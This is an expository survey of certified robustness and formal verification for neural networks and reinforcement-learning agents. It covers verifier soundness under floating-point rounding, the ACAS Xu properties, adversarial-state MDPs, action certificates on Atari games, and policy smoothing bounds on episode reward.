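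*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It tests whether the model's top choice for the next token, a word or piece of a word, provably stays the same under small shifts in the numbers that represent the input words. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. But it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 had let false certificates through in tests, so the results rest partly on testing and are not a proof. The certificates also cover shifts in the numbers, while an attacker changes the words themselves.

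For larger models, researchers usually give up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models using zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and the directions in which a point may move from it. Because several neurons can share a direction, a zonotope preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen propose a representation aimed at large GPT models. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread them over several processors, as developers already do when training large models.

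### When the verifier is wrong

The proofs above treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding drops the 1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. A network's output can therefore depend slightly on the order of its additions, which differs between machines and software libraries.

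Attackers can exploit this gap. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found inputs that changed a network's answer inside regions that a complete verifier had declared safe. They also constructed networks whose weights led an incomplete verifier to false conclusions. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers guarantee soundness under rounding on CPUs but not on GPUs.

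Rounding also caused trouble for the competition's judges. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the input or output conditions by a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the region, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a "counterexample" just outside it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, inputs must meet the conditions exactly, and the judges run the network themselves in a fixed software version. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not use its counterexample to penalise a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software.

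Most wrong answers have more ordinary causes. Agate, an unfinished entry, had 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and its developer mentions a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one wrong or unsupported answer. False proofs are more serious, and the judges normally catch one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool with a zero in the table may still be unsound. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples planted where common attacks are unlikely to find them.

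A better safeguard is to have verifiers output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the cart's network, the proof could record the split on the second neuron and the lines used in each case. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a tool must supply a counterexample, which anyone can run, when it reports a violation, but supplies no evidence when it reports success. These tools often exceed 20,000 lines of code, and researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

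### From classifiers to aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the field's oldest test problems and involves a system that acts. Its neural-network version has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, and selects one based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

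Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017):

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other aircraft is distant and much slower | The score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| 2 | The same | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score |
| 3 | It is straight ahead and approaching | The advisory is not "clear of conflict" |
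| 4 | It is straight ahead, moving away but slower | The advisory is not "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | It is near and approaching from the left | Strong right |
| 6 and 10 | It is far away | "Clear of conflict" |
| 7 | The vertical separation is large | No strong turn |
| 8 | The same, after a weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left |
| 9 | It is near, after a weak right | Strong left |

The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2017 the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds.

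These properties suit an agent better than the classifier certificate does, because each covers a range of physical situations instead of a small ball around one input, and several allow more than one action. But they all concern a single decision. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A system that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy it at every step and could still fly almost straight into the other aircraft. A proof that excludes this has to follow the aircraft's motion from one advisory to the next. Until this year, the competition's standard format could not express a property that uses the same network more than once.

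## What would a certificate for an agent have to promise, and is an unchanged action enough?

The ACAS Xu properties restrict only one advisory at a time, so anyone certifying an agent has to decide first what the certificate should guarantee. In the table below, s is the true state, π is the policy, and B(s) is the set of observations the threat model allows in state s. If the cart's position sensor may be off by up to 10 centimetres, B(s) contains every state with the same velocity as s and a position within 10 centimetres of the true one.

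| Promise | Formula | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| The action at s does not change | π(ŝ) = π(s) for every ŝ in B(s) | The network and B(s) |
| The action changes by at most U | ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ in B(s) | The network and B(s) |
| The total reward stays above a floor J | r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H) ≥ J for every allowed sequence of disturbances | Also the dynamics and rewards, or many trial runs |
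| The agent reaches no unsafe state | s(t) is outside the unsafe set for every allowed sequence and every step t | Also a model of the dynamics, with a bound on its error |
| The agent takes only permitted actions | a(t) is in the permitted set at step t, for every input and every t | A rule that a program can check, and control over every route by which the agent acts |

A guarantee about a single action depends only on the network, so smoothing or bound propagation can prove it. A guarantee that the action won't change is useful to someone who has seen the agent work well in trials and wants to know that a disturbance won't alter what it does. For continuous actions, a suitable guarantee limits how much the action can change, which an engineer can use if they know how much steering error a car tolerates.

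A guaranteed minimum total reward suits an operator who judges the agent by its results, such as the owner of a robot warehouse. People who share a road or a factory floor with the agent care more that it avoids unsafe states. A company whose assistant reads email and makes payments may care most that it takes only permitted actions. An external gate can enforce this without any analysis of the model. However, this guarantee doesn't ensure that the assistant is useful, since one that never acts also satisfies it.

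The guarantees in the table range from covering a single decision to covering everything the agent does, but they are not a strict ranking. An unchanged action is also a bounded change with U = 0. The cart earns 1 for each step it stays on the track, so a guaranteed reward of at least 200 over 200 steps means it never falls off. A floor of 190 allows a fall in the last second. A floor of 190 on the average reward is weaker still, because one episode in twenty could end almost at once.

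### The worst false observation

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the car with the faulty GPS, call their model of false observations the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a state ŝ from the set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment transitions from s.

Theory of this kind usually discounts later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size, with γ slightly below 1, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The value V(s) is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from state s. Without an adversary, the value of a fixed policy satisfies the Bellman equation

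V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the environment then moves to s′. The equation splits the value into the next reward and the value of wherever the agent ends up. With the worst adversary it becomes

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ŝ affects the equation only through the policy. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to remove 99% of it. The method works because, once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which its action is the observation it shows the agent and its reward is the agent's loss.

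This adversary gets a fresh limit at every step. If it instead had a single budget for the whole episode, as in the work of Kumar and colleagues, the state would have to include the remaining budget. The calculation also visits every state in turn, which is feasible for a few thousand states but not for all the possible screens of a video game.

The equation evaluates a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show it any of the three states. With γ = 0.99, the values under attack are:

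| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is the best one without an attack, earning 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. The other three policies ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot influence them.

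No policy in this example is best from every starting state. The best result from state 2 is 100, which requires staying at every step, whatever the adversary shows. But always staying earns 0 from state 1, where a coin toss earns 50. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

The result applies to policies without memory, and Zhang and colleagues suggest policies with memory as further work. In this example, memory would help a great deal if the agent could also see its rewards. The agent could stay for one step, and if it earned nothing, it would know it was in state 1 and could move on. That policy is worth 99, 100 and 100.

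### How much value an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also prove a general limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance between two lists of action probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.7 on one reading and 0.6 on another, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) for any state s and any ŝ in B(s). Then from every state,

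value without attack − value under the worst attack ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × Rmax × D,

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward.

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times Rmax. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. The factor is so large because one altered decision can lose about 100 steps' worth of later reward, and the adversary can alter about 100 decisions that matter. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the action can change in even one state. The theorem has been more useful for training, where Zhang and colleagues penalise networks whose action probabilities shift under small disturbances.

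### When the environment is disturbed instead

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be any member P of an uncertainty set 𝒫. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the worst-case Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V(s) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The minimum is now over the environment's behaviour, and the policy receives the true state s. Finding the best policy also requires a maximum over the action probabilities at s, placed outside the minimum.

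These equations give the right answer if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Grand-Clément proves that if the set is also closed and convex, one policy without memory is best from every starting state. The agent here always knows which state it is in, so it can choose an action for each state separately. The result can fail with false observations, because one reading may stand for several states and the agent must respond the same way in all of them.

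The best policy may still have to be random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent moves from a start state to either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with no reward, and then returns to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If an adversary picks p, an agent that always takes the same action gets no reward. An agent that chooses by coin toss reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is, and its policy has a value of about 25 at γ = 0.99. If the adversary could set the probabilities for each action separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and every policy would have a value of 0. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (2021) notes that the agent never needs to randomise in this more pessimistic model.

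Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. For example, a cart's unknown load is the same in every state. The designer can enlarge the uncertainty set by assuming that the load varies from state to state. The resulting floor is pessimistic, but it is valid because the larger set still contains the truth. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a 2013 proof of this by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem.

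### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

All these equations need a list of states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has when the input is a camera image. So the methods researchers have run on neural networks mostly certify one decision at a time.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes CARRL, a method first presented in 2019. It applies to agents with a network that estimates Q(s,a), the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Such an agent normally takes the action with the highest Q at the state it observes. CARRL instead computes, for each action, a guaranteed lower bound on Q over every state that could have produced the observation, using linear bounds like those of CROWN. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

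Suppose the cart's network gives these values near the right-hand end of the track (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Q at the observed state | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Push right | 84 | 20 | 90 |

The ordinary agent pushes right, but CARRL pushes left because pushing right could be disastrous if the cart is closer to the edge than it seems. CARRL also certifies that its choice is worth at most 20 less than the best action for the true state, since the best action is worth at most 90 and the chosen one at least 70.

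This suits an agent better than a plain robustness check. Everett and colleagues point out that such a check can flag a decision as sensitive but does not provide an alternative action.

One test of CARRL used Cartpole, where the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. An adversary that could shift each of the four state variables by 0.075 cut the reward from 200 to 105. CARRL, set to allow for shifts of 0.1, restored it to 200 but increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In Pong, the adversary could move the ball on the screen by up to seven pixels. This left so few possible positions that the agent could run the network on each one and find the exact worst case.

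Too large a margin makes the agent overcautious. In a simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, the robot kept a greater distance as the margin grew, and at the largest setting it ran away and never reached its goal. Looser bounds are part of the cause. Everett and colleagues add that an extremely cautious robot enters situations unlike those in its training, where its Q-values may be wrong.

That second explanation points to the main weakness of the certificate, which bounds the output of the Q-network and so limits the loss in actual reward only if the network's values are right. Nobody can confirm that without studying the environment. If the values are right, an agent that gives up at most c at every step loses at most c/(1 − γ) in discounted total reward, or 100c at γ = 0.99. A certified loss of 0.1 per step would then reduce the total by at most 10 out of 100, while the loss of 20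 in the cart example would guarantee nothing.

### Certifying that the action stays the same

Zhang and colleagues certify the unchanged action itself, by proving that the chosen action keeps the highest Q-value over all allowed observations. They trained networks to be easy to verify and tested them on four Atari games, with each pixel value allowed to change by 1/255:

| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Steps with a certificate |
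|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

Under the same limit, an ordinary network's Pong score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, an ordinary network's score fell from 34 to 0. Training for the guarantee lowered the Freeway agent's undisturbed score by four points. Another Pong network, trained against simulated attacks instead of verified bounds, also scored 21 under attack, but none of its steps had a certificate.

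For robots with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues compute a bound on how much the action can change. Their training made these bounds a few times smaller on five simulated tasks. They could not use the bounds to derive a guaranteed minimum reward, because that would require knowing how a slightly different action would affect the robot.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use randomized smoothing instead. At each step they average the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. They rescale the averages so that the lowest possible Q-value becomes 0 and the highest 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the rescaled averages of the best action and the runner-up, the action cannot change within the radius

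r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is the two-label formula for classifiers, with Q-values in place of vote shares. But Q-values are often much closer together than vote shares, because one step rarely decides a game. With q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13σ, and the allowance for sampling error reduces it to about 0.10σ. If the two Q-values differ by less than about 0.024, then 10,000 copies are too few to certify any radius. The agent still takes the action with the highest average, because it cannot abstain.

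The results depend heavily on the game. In Freeway, an agent trained with a method called RadialRL reached a radius of 1.6, with brightness running from 0 to 1. This certificate covers a change of 1/255 to every value in a full colour frame, which has an ℓ2 length of about 1.25. Agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4.0 without losing points. An agent that ignored the screen and always moved forward would have an unlimited radius. Since noise at σ = 4.0 is four times the whole range from black to white, it is unclear how much these agents use the screen.

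In Pong, most agents could tolerate a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03. At σ = 0.03, the number of samples alone limits the certified radius to about 0.07. This radius is too small to cover a change of one brightness level (1/255) to every pixel, which bound propagation certified at every step. However, it covers a change of 17 levels to a single pixel, which the bound propagation certificate excludes.

### When an unchanged action is enough

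Action certificates can guarantee a whole episode under strict conditions. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the starting state is known, the adversary can alter only observations, and every state on the undisturbed path has a certificate. The agent then takes the same first action as it would without an attack, so the environment moves to the same second state. That state also has a certificate, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The path and total reward therefore stay the same, even against an adaptive adversary, and if the original path was safe, it remains safe.

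Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent meets these conditions in its test episodes, so its score is guaranteed there, but not from other starting positions. Pong starts at random, and they consider it impractical to check every start. In an environment with random events, every state that chance might produce would need a certificate.

The argument fails if even one state lacks a certificate, because the agent may take a different action there and enter a state that nobody has checked. Finding the worst outcome then requires following each possible action to the end of the episode. If a path passes through n such states with m possible actions in each, up to mⁿ paths need checking. (Zhang and colleagues print this as nᵐ.) Ten states with four actions each give 1,048,576 paths.

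Even a high share of certified steps can therefore leave many paths to check. In an episode of 1,000 steps, BankHeist's 98.4% would leave 16 steps uncertified. Even with only two possible actions at each of those steps, there would be 65,536 paths. RoadRunner's 47.5% would leave 525 uncertified steps and about 10¹⁵⁸ paths.

### Searching the branches

Wu and colleagues carry out this search where it is small enough. They compute a series of radii for each state instead of one. An attack smaller than the first radius leaves only the best action possible, one smaller than the second leaves only the best two, and so on. For a given attack size, their program starts from the initial state and builds a tree of possible episodes by trying every action the radii allow. The lowest total reward in the tree is a lower bound on the total reward under any attack of that size. The program then raises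 the attack size to the next value that makes a new action possible and extends the tree.

Two shortcuts keep the tree smaller. If rewards are never negative, a branch's total can't fall, so the program can drop the branch as soon as its total reaches the lowest found so far. To allow this in Freeway, Wu and colleagues changed the scoring so that failures carry no penalty. The program also stores the states it has explored, so it doesn't search them again when another path leads to them.

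The guaranteed minimum scores hold for one starting state in a deterministic environment, and the search program must be able to return to earlier states and try other actions. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of the Atari games but only ten steps of Cartpole, and some searches took four to five days. In Freeway, the RadialRL agent was guaranteed to score at least 2 against attacks of size 1.2. In Pong, the guaranteed minimum was above zero only for very small attacks.

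The floors also carry a statistical risk. Each state's radii hold with 95% confidence, and by Wu and colleagues' formula, the confidence in the whole tree is 0.95 to the power N, where N is the number of states the attacker might disturb. They expect N to be small in practice, but the confidence falls below one half at N = 14.

An agent can have far more possible paths than states. The cart has two actions at each of 200 steps, which makes 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. But if it starts at rest in the middle, its position is always a multiple of 1 centimetre and its velocity a multiple of 0.1 metres per second, so it can visit at most about 160,000 states without leaving the track. A program can check them all in seconds, and reachable-set methods extend the same idea to continuous states.

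### When the agent leaves the path

The argument for the whole episode also fails if something disturbs the environment itself. If a gust of wind moves the cart to a state off the original path, the certificates for that path no longer apply, with one partial exception. A certificate at s proves that the policy takes the same action throughout a small region around s, so if the gust leaves the cart inside that region, the agent still takes that action.

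But acting as before may be the wrong response. A good controller would push back against the gust. To do that, its actions must depend on its observations, and a large certified radius limits that dependence. A designer who maximises the radius may therefore get an agent that ignores real changes as well as false readings.

Like a classifier's label, an unchanged action can be wrong from the start. In the three-state ring, the policy "always stay" has a perfect certificate in every state but earns no reward when it starts in state 1.

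Conversely, many changed actions are harmless. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong is low just after the serve, when the ball is flying towards the opponent and no move is critical, and rises as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Everett and colleagues count four of Pong's six actions as having no effect, so an attack that swaps one of these for another does no harm. In RoadRunner, more than half the steps lacked a certificate, yet the attacks did not lower the score.

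A simple controller for the cart can lack a certificate at every step and still be provably safe. One such controller pushes left when p + v is above 0 and right otherwise, where p is the position and v the velocity. From rest in the middle, the undisturbed cart repeats a cycle of four states and never moves more than a centimetre. If the position reading can be wrong by up to 15 centimetres at every step, the error can reverse the action in each of the four states, so none of the 200 steps has a certificate.

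To see that the cart is safe anyway, write y for p + v. The transition rule gives

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 (v(t) + a(t)), and p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + 0.1 y(t).

Suppose p and y are both within 0.3125 of zero, as they are at the start. Then v = y − p is at most 0.625 in size, and y changes by at most 0.1625 in one step. If y is above 0.15, the controller pushes left whatever the allowed error, which lowers y. If y is below −0.15, it always pushes right, which raises y. Between those values, the adversary can choose the push, but one step can take y no further than 0.15 + 0.1625 = 0.3125 from zero. The new p is a weighted average of the old p and y, so it stays within the same limit. The same argument then applies to every later step.

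So the cart never gets more than a third of a metre from the middle, whatever the adversary does with the sensor. The proof holds however individual actions change, but it depends on the cart's transition rule, which none of the action certificates use.

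## Can the total reward of a whole episode be certified?

The safety proof for the cart needs the cart's transition rule, but for most agents nobody knows that rule. Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing needs only trial runs. It gives a lower bound on the total reward of an episode, or on the probability that the episode succeeds, and the bound holds even if individual actions change.

The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before passing it to the policy. It runs the policy once per step, whereas the smoothing method of Wu and colleagues averages 10,000 noisy copies at each step. During testing, the certifier runs the noisy agent for thousands of episodes without an adversary, records how often it succeeds, and calculates how far an adversary with an ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode could lower that rate. As with classifiers, the guarantee covers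 only the agent with added noise.

### When the adversary learns from the noise

If the adversary had to fix all its disturbances in advance, the theorem for classifiers would apply almost unchanged. The noise from all the steps would form one long list of random numbers, and the episode would act as a classifier that labels each list "success" or "failure". Without an attack, the lists follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The attack shifts this distribution by at most B, so the flat-boundary argument gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

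An adaptive adversary changes the shape of the second cloud. Suppose the cart's true position is 0 at both of two steps, and the controller pushes left if the noisy reading is above 0 and right otherwise. The adversary leaves the first reading alone and sees from the push whether the first noise value was positive. It then shifts the second reading up by B after a push to the left and down by B after a push to the right. On a plot of the second reading against the first, the undisturbed cloud is round, and the attack moves its right half up and its left half down. The boundary of the worst region is no longer a straight line, so the calculation for classifiers doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with two steps.

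### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Their proof replaces the adversary with simpler ones that are at least as damaging in the worst case.

The first step of the proof is to replace a randomized adversary with a deterministic one. The randomized adversary's expected damage is an average over its coin tosses, so at least one outcome of the tosses is at least as bad for the agent as that average. An adversary that always acts as if the coins had fallen that way therefore does at least as much damage. It also gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unused, so we can assume that it uses the whole budget by the last step.

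The main step of the proof merges the last two shifts into one. The history up to the earlier shift determines the size of both, because the last shift uses all the remaining budget. The noise is equally wide in all directions, so the worst possible loss depends only on the length of the combined shift. If the last two shifts have lengths 3 and 4, for example, the proof replaces them with a single shift of length 5 in one coordinate of the earlier observation. Repeating this from the end of the episode back to the start leaves an adversary that uses the whole budget B on one coordinate of the first observation and doesn't change any later ones.

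This adversary has no earlier noise to react to, and the noise in that one coordinate follows an ordinary bell curve. The rest is the one-dimensional calculation for classifiers. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least p when nobody interferes, then under any attack within the budget

P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The result means that no combination of agent, environment and adversary can do worse than an imaginary game in which the first reading determines the total reward. It does not mean that the first step is the best time to attack a real agent, and in Pong it usually isn't.

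"Success" can be any condition on the whole episode, such as a total reward above some threshold or a cart that never leaves the track. The environment and its starting state may both be random, which the certificates built from single actions could not easily handle. The adversary may adapt to everything that has happened so far, but it must choose each disturbance before the agent draws the noise for that step. An attacker who could predict the random-number generator could cancel the noise, and the theorem would no longer apply.

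The same arithmetic appears in differential privacy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, study image classifiers that look at a picture in several noisy steps, where each step may depend on the results of earlier ones. If an attack of length r meets noise σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the steps together give the same guarantee as a single step in which the ratio of attack to noise is

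√( (r/σ₁)² + (r/σ₂)² + … ).

They conclude that choosing the looks adaptively gives the same radius as choosing the same looks in advance. In their setting the defence adapts to earlier noise, while in policy smoothing the attacker does. For an agent whose observations are off by ε at each of T steps, the formula gives ε√T/σ, which equals B/σ in the theorem.

### From success rates to expected reward

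When the total reward is a number, the certifier applies the theorem to every level the reward might reach. If rewards are whole numbers and never negative, the expected total is the chance of getting at least 1, plus the chance of getting at least 2, and so on. Here is an invented agent that can earn up to 3, attacked with a budget of B = σ:

| Total reward | Chance without attack | Floor under attack |
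|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| At least 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| At least 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Expected total (sum) | 2.39 | 1.68 |

The certifier has to estimate the chances in the middle column from trial episodes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error at all levels at once. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points, so even if every trial episode succeeds, the certifier can only guarantee a success rate of at least 0.986.

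Because the reward in Cartpole is the number of steps survived, Kumar and colleagues could use a slightly better method. They estimated the chance of survival separately for each of the 200 steps and divided the 5% risk of error among these estimates. Such estimates become more precise as the survival rate approaches 1, so if the agent survives every sampled run, its chance of survival is shown to be at least 0.999 at every step.

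The result is a floor on the average over many episodes, not on each one.

### A tight bound and a known environment

Kumar and colleagues use a one-step game to prove that their bound is tight. The agent takes a rewarded action when the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and an unrewarded action otherwise. They set the threshold so that the agent succeeds with probability p. An adversary that adds B to that number lowers the success rate to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), so nobody can prove a higher floor from p, B and σ alone.

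The same idea works for expected reward. The reward in the one-step game can be made to decrease gradually as the reading rises, so that undisturbed play gives the same distribution of rewards as the trial episodes. A single shift of B then lowers the chance of reaching every reward level by as much as the bound allows. So even with a complete record of the trial rewards, we can't guarantee a higher minimum for expected reward.

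A particular environment may allow a much better guarantee. The simple cart controller stays within a third of a metre of the middle when its position reading is wrong by up to 15 centimetres at every step. Over 200 steps, such errors require a budget of up to 0.15 × √200, or about 2.1 metres. To guarantee a success rate above 0.9 under that budget, starting from 0.99, policy smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2 metres. That is half the length of the track, so the controller could hardly steer with such noisy readings. The proof for the cart avoids this problem because it uses the transition rule, which rules out the games in which one bad reading is fatal.

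### Longer episodes

The theorem makes no direct reference to the length of the episode, but the budget usually depends on it. Suppose that the noisy agent succeeds 99% of the time at every length, that σ = 1, and that a faulty sensor can be off by 0.1 at every step. The errors use a budget of 0.1√T over T steps:

| Steps | Budget B | Floor on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
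| 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 5.00 | 0.004 |

The designer would have to raise σ to 3.16 to keep the floor at 0.91 for 1,000 steps, but more noise usually lowers the success rate used to calculate the floor.

Trial runs alone can't support a better floor than this declining one, even if we limit the error to 0.1 at each step, which rules out the single huge disturbance that a budget of 3.16 allows. Suppose an environment adds up all the noisy readings and counts the episode as a success if the sum stays below a threshold. Over T steps, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√T, while a steady error of 0.1 shifts the sum by 0.1T. The ratio of this shift to the noise is again 0.1√T/σ, so the steady error lowers the success rate all the way to the floor.

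Kumar and colleagues had a related problem with Pong. They obtained useful certificates for a single round, which takes about 100 steps, but not for a full game, which lasts until one player scores 21 points. Each round starts almost from scratch, with only the ball's momentum and the paddle positions carried over, so an attacker with a small budget can spoil only a few rounds. But the theorem also covers games in which one disturbance ruins everything that follows, so the reward it guarantees for a full game of Pong can be too low.

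If the noisy agent wins all 10,000 trial games by 21 to 0, its certified average score, on a scale from −21 to 21, is about 3.5 for an attack budget of 2σ and −12 for a budget of 3σ, whether or not the rounds are independent. In the experiments, the certified average for the full game no longer exceeded the score of an ordinary agent under attack. An attacker who wants to affect every round needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise cannot grow with it because the agent still has to see the ball.

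### Tests on four tasks

The experiments used 10,000 episodes for each certificate, with 95% confidence:

| Task | What the agent observes | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Position, speed, angle and turning speed | Up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| One-round Pong | 84 by 84 grey image | About 100 steps | 1 for winning the round |
| Freeway | 84 by 84 grey image | 250 steps | Points for crossing the road |
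| Mountain Car | Position and speed | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal |

Mountain Car has a continuous action, the car's acceleration, which policy smoothing handles without any change.

Most of the agents chose actions from several recent observations. The adversary could alter each observation only once, when it arrived, and the altered version then stayed in the agent's memory with its noise. The Atari games also repeated some of the agent's actions at random. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, and attacks on its observations would have no effect.

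Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary agents with an adversary that saves its budget. It acts only when it can make the agent choose an action with a much lower estimated value, and it stops enlarging the disturbance as soon as the agent's choice changes. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, ordinary agents under this attack scored below the minimum score certified for the smoothed agents. Smoothed agents would therefore score higher even under the worst possible attack than ordinary agents did under this one. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

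Part of the contrast in Cartpole comes from the design of the ordinary agent. An ordinary agent that used the last five observations was much easier to attack than one that used only the latest, although a single observation contains everything needed to balance the pole. The smoothed agents had useful certificates in both versions.

The same kind of attack did little harm to the smoothed agents, which scored well above their floors. The floors may be pessimistic for these games, or the attack may have been weak. A smoothed agent acts on one noisy observation, so an attacker who doesn't know the noise in advance can make a bad action more likely but can't guarantee it. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) argues that earlier work overestimated the robustness of smoothed agents, and it introduces a stronger attack on them. Under the strongest attack tested, the paper's own smoothed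 agents earned 2.52 times the reward of the best earlier ones on tasks with discrete actions and 1.80 times on tasks with continuous actions. These figures measure resistance to known attacks, so they don't raise any certified floor.

### Training for a higher floor

Since the theorem holds for any policy, a better policy can raise the certified minimum reward without a new proof. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents on noisy observations, which does not directly optimize that minimum. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a training penalty when the estimated value of the best action is too close to that of the runner-up. A wide gap makes a disturbance less likely to change the action.

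Adding this penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning made the agent overestimate its future rewards, so Wang and colleagues train two networks. A reference network learns the values in the usual way, and the deployed network learns to imitate its choices while widening the gap. The mathematical argument for the penalty uses several approximations, but these cannot make the certificate unsound, because Wang and colleagues certify the finished agent by policy smoothing with 10,000 fresh games.

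The gains were largest on the simpler tasks. In Cartpole with five observations and σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with training on noise alone. It also did clearly better in Highway, a driving simulation. The improvement was smaller on Atari games. The method works only for discrete actions, and its training took about twice as long on most tasks.

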